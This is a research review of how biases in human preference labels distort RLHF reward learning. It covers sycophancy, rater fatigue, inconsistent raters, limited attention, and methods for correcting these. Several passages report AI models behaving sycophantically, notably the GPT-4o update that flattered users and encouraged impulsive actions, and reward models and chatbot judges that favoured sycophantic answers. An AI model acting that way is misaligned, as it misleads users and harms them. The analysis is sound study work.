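A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. On 299 examples, its judgments of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed with the claim more strongly than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less strongly.

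| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall, and the most common result in each dataset was a tie. In HH-RLHF, the preference was much stronger when the user was right about a fact than when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. This suggests that Sharma and colleagues' result for the same dataset partly reflects a reasonable preference for answers that agree with correct users. But Chatbot Arena's users preferred agreement most strongly where it was least appropriate. That result may be based on few comparisons, since the study's table includes any category with more than 100.

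Human feedback can teach a model to flatter users even when the raters make no mistakes. If most users in a dataset are right, the answers that agree with them will usually be better, and a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general. A chatbot trained with that reward model would then also agree with users who are wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

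The update had introduced an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Thumbs-up ratings differ from contractors' comparisons because the person giving the rating is usually the one the answer flatters.

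OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model, but measuring whether users like a model can't detect that it pleases them too much. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.

The case supports the claim that feedback can cause sycophancy, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison that isolated the thumbs-up signal. Sycophancy may also have other sources. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of it increased while Claude 2 was learning from its reward model, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began. OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested the effect of such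 information in 14 models. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training.

### Tired, distressed and prejudiced raters

Distressing or exhausting work may also change which answers raters prefer, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose in a 2026 paper. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. The paper proposes an audit to test this hypothesis but doesn't measure an effect.

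The paper calculates the size of such an effect in a hypothetical case. If 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference shifts toward that answer by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points. Collecting more ratings does not reduce this shift.

Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their ratings contain about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The standard error of a 50% preference rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, which could easily hide a 3-point shift. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

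The indirect evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain, high workloads and insecure contracts. Some of these workers may also compare chatbot answers, but public records don't show how many. Preference datasets rarely include time on task, breaks or workload, so outsiders can't easily test for ordinary fatigue. If a dataset includes timestamps and rater IDs, an auditor could check whether raters' choices drift during a session.

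Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires companies' private records. Outsiders could check whether a model's validating style appears mainly in conversations about crisis or loss, but that pattern would be weak evidence, since a developer might have wanted extra warmth there.

Researchers have measured how raters' social attitudes affect their labels, mostly in the related task of labelling toxic language. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked people with varied backgrounds and politics to rate social media posts. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A system trained on their labels could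 learn to flag posts because of their dialect and to miss anti-Black abuse.

We can't assume that the same attitudes influence chatbot comparisons equally strongly. The differences between Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three datasets may partly reflect who the raters are, but the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions. To separate these causes, different groups would have to rate the same answers under the same instructions.

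### When the question creates the answer

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no preference for their ratings to distort, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. It treats RLHF as a kind of survey and draws on sixty years of research into how surveys go wrong. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave answers that had little relation to one another. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Later studies found that far fewer people express a view when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

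Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types:

| Type of response | What it is | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone who has no opinion | Ask again later and see whether the score changes widely, especially where there is little to have an opinion about |
| Constructed preference | An opinion put together when the question is asked | Ask the same thing in different words |
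| Measurement artefact | A result of the task itself, such as misreading it or understanding a term differently | Look for high scores for obvious failures, swap the order of options, and interview raters or compare groups |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, though perhaps not a settled one | Check that it survives changes of time, wording and order, and fits the person's related views and choices |

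They tested the first check on PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

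These counts don't show how common each type is, because the 44 cases were selected for their conflicting scores and the classes depend on the researchers' judgement of the content. The researchers decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

The second check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

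Two of these pairs show the difference between noise and systematic bias. For the pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points between versions, but they moved in both directions, so the changes mostly cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, 24% changed by that much and the average fell from 80 to 65, a shift that averaging would not remove.

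Other figures in the paper overstate the problem. It counts 240 of 673 pairs of PluriHarms scores as inconsistent because they differ by at least 15 points. But four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance, and about 106 of the 240 gaps came from raters who gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as the researchers expected.

### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the least consistent PluriHarms raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Both figures need correction. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall mean by only 6.6 points.

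The flipped labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. The appendix lists 17 flips when the draw included only the more consistent raters, and 11 when it included only the less consistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips is 11%. The reported figure seems to combine both counts, which total 28 flips, or 18.7%.

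The definition of consistency matters more than either correction. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's scores, rather than using repeated questions. Suppose two raters vary equally overall, and both score five prompts about animal cruelty that range from mild to graphic. One gives every prompt 95, and the other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second rater counts as less consistent, but may be distinguishing between degrees of harm. This definition could also help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, since someone who gives high scores to everything in a harmful theme has both a high average and little variation.

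Filtering might therefore remove careful judgements as well as careless ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so companies couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring. They suggest repeating some questions, which is more practical. In a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

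### Ambivalence and real disagreement

Someone who scores the same answer differently on two occasions may have mixed feelings about it. When a chatbot gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one PRISM rater scored the reply 87 and later 54. The reply was balanced but also evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time. If a person prefers answer A three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry model can accurately represent this as a weak preference, with log-odds of 1.1.

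Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for many constructed preferences, but they object that the same model treats people who have no opinion, and people whose choice depends on the wording, in the same way. They concede that very unstable opinions and absent ones can produce identical scores. Repeating a question can therefore show that a rating is unreliable without showing why. Carelessness does not fully explain the inconsistencies, since they report that these persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

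Disagreement between raters raises a similar problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions should resolve the disagreement if they have only read the word differently, but not if they want different things from a chatbot, and then averaging their ratings may satisfy neither. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and colleagues in which, on subjective tasks, models that kept each rater's view separate could outperform models trained on majority votes. This suggests that at least some disagreement follows a pattern that a majority vote discards.

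Raters can be consistent and still be wrong. A rater who always mistakes confidence for accuracy, or always penalises a dialect, will pass a test that repeats the same question. Hosking and colleagues could expose the confusion of confidence with accuracy by checking facts. To identify bias against a dialect, researchers have to decide which judgements about toxicity to accept.

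## What can be learned from the choices of raters with limited attention?

A rater with dozens of comparisons to make can check a date in seconds, but checking a proof might take an hour. Raters therefore have to decide what to look at, and their votes reflect only the differences they notice. In 1960 the economists Block and Marschak wrote that someone might waver between two options because they have trouble perceiving how the options differ, or because they find them almost equally desirable. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, argues that choices alone can't show which reason applies.

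### Attention as a cost

The theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims developed in the early 2000s, treats attention as something people spend. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, explain, a person could learn almost anything about their options, but learning takes effort, so they look closely only where it seems worthwhile. In symbols, they maximise

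E[u] − κ·I

where u is the payoff from the final choice, I is the amount of information they take in, and κ is the cost of each unit. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, describe I as proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person would expect to ask. They prove that the best strategy for choosing between two answers gives

log-odds = log(p/(1 − p)) + Δ/κ

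Here Δ is the true difference in reward, and p is how often the person picks the first answer across all the cases they expect to meet. The first term, η, is a shift that comes from what the person believed before looking. The second term is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/κ.

For example, suppose κ = 1 and the longer of two answers is either better by 1 or worse by 1. A rater who believes that longer answers are better 60% of the time will pick the longer one 87% of the time when it is better and 48% of the time when it is worse. If the rater's belief rises above 73%, reading stops being worth the effort, and they pick the longer answer every time.

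Raising the stakes has the same effect on choices as reducing the effort that attention takes. A rater who earns the same for any answer therefore has little reason to look closely.

Maćkowiak and colleagues think the theory best fits decisions that people make repeatedly, because people then have time to learn what is worth checking. Rating chatbot answers is that kind of work. The theory's usual measure of information is less convincing, because it implies that telling 49 balls from 51 takes no more attention than telling 10 from 90, although people find the first task much harder. A realistic model of raters has to allow for some differences being harder to see than others.

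### Close pairs and hidden pairs

Xing does this by letting β and η in the earlier formula, log-odds = η + βΔ, vary between comparisons. Rational inattention motivates this model but doesn't strictly imply it, because Xing also uses η for the effects of order and format.

In this model, raters can split almost evenly for two reasons. The answers may be close in quality (Δ = 0.1, β = 1), or they may differ greatly in a way that raters mostly miss (Δ = 2, β = 0.05). In both cases the log-odds are 0.1, so the better answer wins 52.5% of the votes, and a Bradley–Terry learner gives the two answers nearly equal scores. If the difference raters miss is a dangerous error in a fluent answer, training a chatbot on those scores does almost nothing to discourage such errors.

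The misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that such pairs exist, since crowdworkers did worse when the falsehood was harder to spot.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Xing gives an example in which most raters choose correctly in every comparison, but the learned ranking is wrong. Three answers have true rewards of A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. There are no shifts, but β differs between pairs, and ε is a small positive number.

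| Pair | True difference | β | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

Bradley–Terry has to explain these votes with one score per answer. Since votes reveal only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues note, we can set C's score to 0 and call the other two a and b. For small log-odds, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, a straight line, so fitting the votes amounts to a least-squares problem. If raters see each pair equally often, the learner minimises

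(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations:

2a − b = 2ε
2b − a = 4ε

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, so the learner ranks B first. B's advantage over C is easy to see, so raters choose B by a wide margin. A's advantage over C is twice as large but harder to see, so raters choose A by a smaller margin, and the learner infers from this that A is worse than B. The result doesn't depend on the straight-line approximation. At ε = 0.4, an exact fit gives A about 0.98 and B about 1.11, and predicts that A will beat B 47% of the time, compared with the actual 60%.

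Collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't help, but changing how often raters compare each pair could. If they compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, A would come out ahead by about 2ε/7. The learned ranking therefore depends partly on which comparisons the developer collects.

The reversal happens only if attention varies a lot between pairs. With these rewards and equal sampling, and with the same β for the two pairs that include A, the β for B and C has to be more than four times as high as for those pairs. Ranking the answers by which one wins the majority of choices in each pair would also avoid the mistake here. But that only works when there are no shifts and raters have compared the relevant pairs directly, and a reward model has to score new answers that nobody has compared.

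### Can one reward explain all the votes?

There is a simple test for whether any set of scores could fit the votes exactly. If each log-odds is a difference between two scores, adding them around a loop must give zero:

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

In Xing's example, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε instead of zero, so no set of scores fits. If the log-odds around every loop add up to zero, a fitting set of scores always exists. To find it, we can set one answer's score to 0 and score each other answer by adding up the log-odds along any path from it to that one, since every path gives the same total.

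Choices can fail this test without majorities forming a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) distinguishes the two, and notes that preferences can have a cyclic component and still put the options in a consistent order. According to Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, that consistency is lost when the cyclic component dominates the rest.

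Passing the test doesn't show that the scores are right, either. A fixed bonus for a certain format, for example, cancels around every loop.

### What more votes can't settle

Xing also proves that votes alone can't separate rewards, attention and shifts, a special case of the problem that behaviour alone doesn't reveal both a person's values and their biases. The proof is short. Choose any rewards v and any values of β, and set the shift for each pair to

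η = observed log-odds − β·(difference in v)

The model then reproduces the votes exactly. For instance, we could reverse the true order in the example, so that C is the best answer (A = 0, B = 1 and C = 2), and set every β to 1. With ε = 0.4, shifts of 1.4 for A over B, 2.4 for A over C and 3 for B over C reproduce every vote.

If shifts are ruled out, we can infer the order of the rewards from the majority votes, but not how much they differ. Rewards of A = 10, B = 1 and C = 0 fit the votes as well as the true rewards do if β is 0.044 for A and B, 0.04 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. A larger neural network wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the competing explanations predict the same votes.

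Even when β is known and there is no shift, low attention makes votes expensive. Suppose we want to know which of two answers is better, and the difference between them is δ. When βδ is small, the better answer wins about 1/2 + βδ/4 of the votes, and the standard error of that share after n votes is about 1/(2√n). The lead equals one standard error when

n = 4/(β²δ²)

Xing proves that no method can improve on this scaling. To keep the chance of picking the wrong answer below 5%, a learner needs at least 3.24/(β²δ²) votes. With δ = 1, the minimum is 324 votes at β = 0.1 and 32,400 at β = 0.01, and no number of votes is enough at β = 0.

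Under Xing's model, raters may split evenly on a pair because they can't see the difference, and then each vote gives almost no information. A developer who tries to save votes by asking about the most evenly split pairs, where each vote is most informative in the standard model, may therefore learn little. For such pairs, extra time or better tools, which raise β, could help more than extra votes.

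### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for these patterns in 57,477 real votes comparing 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then measured the cyclic share of the votes, which is the fraction of the variation in log-odds (squared and weighted by how often each pair appears) that no set of scores can reproduce.

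The cyclic share in the real data was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley–Terry model held exactly. The average cyclic share in these datasets was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them had a share as high as the real data.

This is fairly good evidence that no single reward fits the pooled votes, but the misfit is small. After correcting for sampling noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, out of a maximum of one. The result also depends on how ties are treated, which made up 31% of the comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win for each side raises the p-value to 0.06. Raters may well declare a tie when they can't see a difference, so dropping ties could remove many of the hidden pairs that the theory is about.

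The evidence that limited attention is the cause is weaker. The excess was largest for coding prompts (8.1%, against 4.5% expected by chance), where answers are hard to check, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematical prompts, although their answers are also hard to check.

### Could differing tastes cause the cycles?

Pooling votes from people who disagree can produce the same pattern. Suppose every voter pays full attention, with β = 1 and no shift. Half of them value three chatbots at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half like all three equally. Each voter fits Bradley–Terry perfectly. In the pooled votes, the first chatbot beats the second, and the second beats the third, with log-odds of 0.80 each. A single reward would require the first to beat the third with log-odds of 1.60, the sum of the two, but the pooled log-odds are 1.05.

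Stronger disagreement among raters can produce cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the 18th century. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, show that a model of majority voting can generate cycles of any length and strength, even though each simulated voter chooses according to noisy utilities.

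One person's votes can form cycles too. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) points out that this can happen when options have several aspects and different aspects matter most in different comparisons. A voter might compare two chatbots on accuracy and the next two on tone. The switch could be a failure of attention, or the voter might reasonably care about different things in different conversations.

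Chatbot Arena pools votes across people and prompts, and Xing acknowledges that this could explain the cycles. Researchers could separate the causes by having the same people compare the same answers with different amounts of time. Looking more closely should reduce the cycles caused by limited attention but not those caused by differing tastes.

### What response times add

The time a rater takes can provide information that the vote doesn't. The standard account in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up at an average speed v until it reaches a threshold a in favour of one option. A higher threshold means a more cautious person. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the formulas:

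P(choosing the better option) = σ(2av)
average decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av)

We can learn only the product of a and v from votes alone. A hasty rater with a = 0.5 and v = 0.4 and a cautious rater with a = 2 and v = 0.1 both pick the better answer 60% of the time, but the cautious rater takes 16 times as long on average. Dividing the average vote (counting +1 for one option and −1 for the other) by the average time gives v/a, which is 0.8 for the hasty rater and 0.05 for the cautious one.

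Xing examined this with data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while their response times carried more (0.035 bits). The effect of the true difference on choices, which corresponds to β, varied sixfold between participants.

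Xing concludes that response times are enough to distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that raters failed to see. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the difference between the bars was always visible. In the drift-diffusion model, v is the rate at which evidence reaches the rater. A well-hidden error lowers v just as a tiny difference would, so a diligent rater who can't find the error would look like one comparing two equally good answers. Response times are better suited to detecting raters who rush.

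*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* finds that response times add a lot of information when preferences are strong and little when they are weak, as when votes are nearly even. For example, an online shopper who skips almost every product reveals more by how quickly they skip each one than by the skips themselves.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that votes and response times together can recover the average preference of raters with differing tastes, even if each anonymous rater votes only once. They tested the method on 98 people's choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. At the largest sample size, its estimate had a similarity of about 0.998 to the average of the individual preferences (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley–Terry.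 The proof assumes that all raters have the same threshold, which is doubtful if some are much more careful than others.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. Because some people read faster and some texts are harder, it compares response times only within similar groups, such as one rater's own votes, and uses only the order of those times. In simulations, the method matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. But the response times were simulated too, and the tests on language models used agreement between raters instead of response times.

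### Where people look

Eye movements offer more direct evidence of attention. In the bar experiment, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as a full step in the true difference. This resembles a shift η towards whatever the person looks at. However, people may look longer at an option because they already lean towards it.

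A system can also try to direct attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature of each comparison its own β, so that a feature the person ignores has no effect on their choice. The robot works out from earlier demonstrations which features its user neglected, such as how close a cup of coffee comes to a person. It then shows two movements that differ in a neglected feature and tells the user to focus on it. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved the rewards the robot learned. The method depends on knowing which features people have neglected. For example, a chatbot developer can ask raters to check the dosage in a medical answer, but only after someone has realised that the errors are in the dosages.

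## Which methods correct preference learning for bias, and how well do they work?

Developers can deal with a bias before it reaches the data by directing raters' attention. They can also change the assumed model of how people choose, give suspect labels less weight, add training examples that discourage a learned bias, or change the question that raters answer. Researchers have tried all of these methods, but seldom on labels known to contain systematic errors made by real people.

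### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

When people compare two video clips of a robot or a vehicle, the standard model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the higher total, known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their model uses regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available:

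regret = Σ [V*(x) − Q*(x, y)]

V* and Q* are the values of a state and an action for someone who plans perfectly, as defined by the Bellman equation. The probability of preferring clip A to clip B is σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because it lengthens the whole trip from five steps to nine. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip. A learner that assumed partial return could explain such a strong preference only by inferring that the squares near the destination are rewarding in themselves.

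Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right best policies. Comparisons based on partial return can fail to do so in three situations:

- **The task can end early.** Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect a comparison between clips of equal length. But if each step earns 1 instead of costing 1, the best policy is never to arrive.
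- **People choose without noise.** An even gamble between winning 11 and losing 10 is worth taking, and one between winning 9 and losing 10 is not. People who judge only outcomes rank a win above playing safe, and playing safe above a loss, in both cases.
- **Each clip lasts one step.** The comparisons then contain no information about the discount factor.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching subjects the rewards in a delivery game and collecting 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which means they typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The regret model also led to near-perfect driving more often when the learner had few comparisons, but both models did well with many. The researchers had collected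 some of the data specifically to help the partial return model, so the test gave it an advantage.

The regret model corrects a mistake in the learner's assumptions but not mistakes in the person's judgement, because it assumes that people can recognise a good decision. If someone overestimates the chance that a risky shortcut will work, they will prefer clips that take it, and the learner will infer that the shortcut is more rewarding than it is. The regret model also makes the same predictions as the model it replaces when both options start from the same point and run to the end of a predictable task. This is usually the case for chatbots, since an answer usually counts as a single complete step.

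### Does KTO correct loss aversion or fit it?

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built part of prospect theory into the training of language models. In the theory, people value an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z₀:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money, the median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

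KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, by minimising the average of

λ_y − v(x, y)

where

v = λ_D·σ(b(r − z₀)) for a good answer
v = λ_U·σ(b(z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

Here r = log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the new and old models, which is the average of r over the new model's own answers. The constant b sets how quickly the value levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad answers count, and λ_y is whichever applies to y. Training therefore makes good answers more likely relative to the reference point and bad answers less likely.

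KTO treats the value function as what people want and maximises it. If λ_U is larger than λ_D, training puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on producing good ones, as a loss-averse person would wish. KTO can therefore fit loss aversion, but it doesn't correct for it, because it doesn't estimate how people would judge the answers without that bias.

The standard settings don't reflect human loss aversion, because the weights on good and bad answers, λ_D and λ_U, are both 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers 1 to 1.5 times as much weight as bad ones, after adjusting for the number of examples of each. In one test they gave bad answers twice as much weight as good ones, close to the human loss-aversion estimate of 2.25. Compared with equal weights, this lowered scores from 52.6% to 30.5% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 53.5% to 47.0% on school mathematics,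 but slightly raised a programming score. They suggest that giving bad answers more weight may suit tasks such as preventing toxic text.

Extra weight on good answers could offset the loss aversion of raters who complain too readily. But Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the range because it improved benchmark scores, and didn't measure whether any rater was loss-averse. They also say that the value function for money almost certainly differs from how people judge text. A more basic mismatch is that the gains and losses in KTO are changes in a model's probabilities, which raters never see.

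KTO nevertheless works well as a training method. It scored 53.5% on the mathematics test, against 40.0% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that fits the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons using b·r as the reward. One possible reason is how the two methods treat labels that contradict the rest of the data. Suppose b = 0.1 and the model gives an answer labelled good such a low probability that its r is 30 below the reference point. KTO's update to raise that probability is then only 18% as strong as it would be at the reference point. DPO's update is almost twice as strong when the preferred answer's r is 30 below the rejected answer's as when the two are equal.

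Ignoring labels that contradict the rest helps if those labels are random mistakes. But if most raters share a bias, the few correct labels contradict the rest, so KTO may ignore them. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can neglect examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and that its default settings favour the majority when raters disagree.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add the distorted probabilities that KTO leaves out. In prospect theory, a person perceives a probability a of doing at least this well as

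a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, a 10% chance feels like 19% and a 90% chance like 70%. The method selects which parts of each answer to learn from so that the training data roughly follow these perceived probabilities. In a test of instruction-following, models trained on their own fresh answers had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those of models trained on a fixed collection. The new method closed this gap using the fixed collection, provided the collection's answers were good enough.

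This method also fits a bias instead of removing it, and it assumes that people misperceive the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes. It also helped with mathematical problems, where a program can check the answer and human perception should hardly matter. Its success may therefore come more from steadier training than from an accurate model of people.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

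Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to remove bias by giving each label its own rationality parameter. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that bias influenced the rater's choice. The learner then sets

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where the logistic function is the σ of earlier formulas, θ is the threshold at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A label with D = 0.2 therefore gets a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002. With such a steep curve, the method comes close to filtering, since it keeps some labels almost whole and nearly discards others.

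The experiment used a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. Each question had two answers, one correct and one typical of the bias, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times for every correct choice, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train a language model. On 2,900 new questions, the language model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time. The same model without this training scored 42.4%, and versions trained with a fixed β scored about 1.7%.

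No fixed β could have worked. With three biased labels to one correct label, the learner looks for a difference in reward Δ that makes σ(βΔ) = 1/4, so Δ = −1.1/β. Changing β changes the size of Δ but never its sign. When β varies between labels, the correct answer gets the higher reward as long as the β for correct labels is more than three times the β for biased ones. With five biased labels to one, it has to be more than five times as high. The results became worse as the share of biased labels grew:

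| Biased labels for each correct label | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

A lower β weakens a biased label but can't reverse it. The method has no term for a shift η towards one answer. If the same bias leads every rater to the wrong answer on a question, the learner still favours that answer at any β above zero and learns nothing at a β of zero. The method succeeds when some raters choose correctly and the judge can tell which ones.

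The judge therefore has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, Horter and colleagues also tried basing β only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias. Accuracy was 9.4%, no better than the 9.9% with a fixed β, because correct and biased labels for the same question were down-weighted equally. Basing β on the chosen answer gave 54.6%. The test had only 21 questions, and the main version of the method did not do significantly better on it than the untrained model.

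The gains also depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. Since the fixed-β model was almost always wrong, the trained model probably learned those four biases almost fully and ended up worse than if it had never trained on the labels.

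The test was also favourable because every question had a known right answer, which the researchers used to choose k and θ. They also annotated 20 examples of each bias to find the types that the judge consistently scored backwards, and then reversed those scores. In disputes about tone or morality, which have no such answers, the method could discard a value that the rater sincerely holds, which is why Horter and colleagues discuss the risk of paternalism. Filtering out whole raters is cruder still, because Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of consistency could exclude careful people.

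### Adding examples that discourage a bias

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests a correction that doesn't require identifying which labels are biased. The paper covers preference models, including reward models and chatbots acting as judges, and five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

To isolate each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of it, then rewrite the result to take it out again. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers then measured how often the models preferred the version with more of the feature, and how often the models disagreed with most of the human judges.

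The models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases overall. Four reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, roughly as often as people did. Three chatbots acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. This is a concern for Horter and colleagues' method, because a judge that favours sycophantic answers may not flag a rater who does the same.

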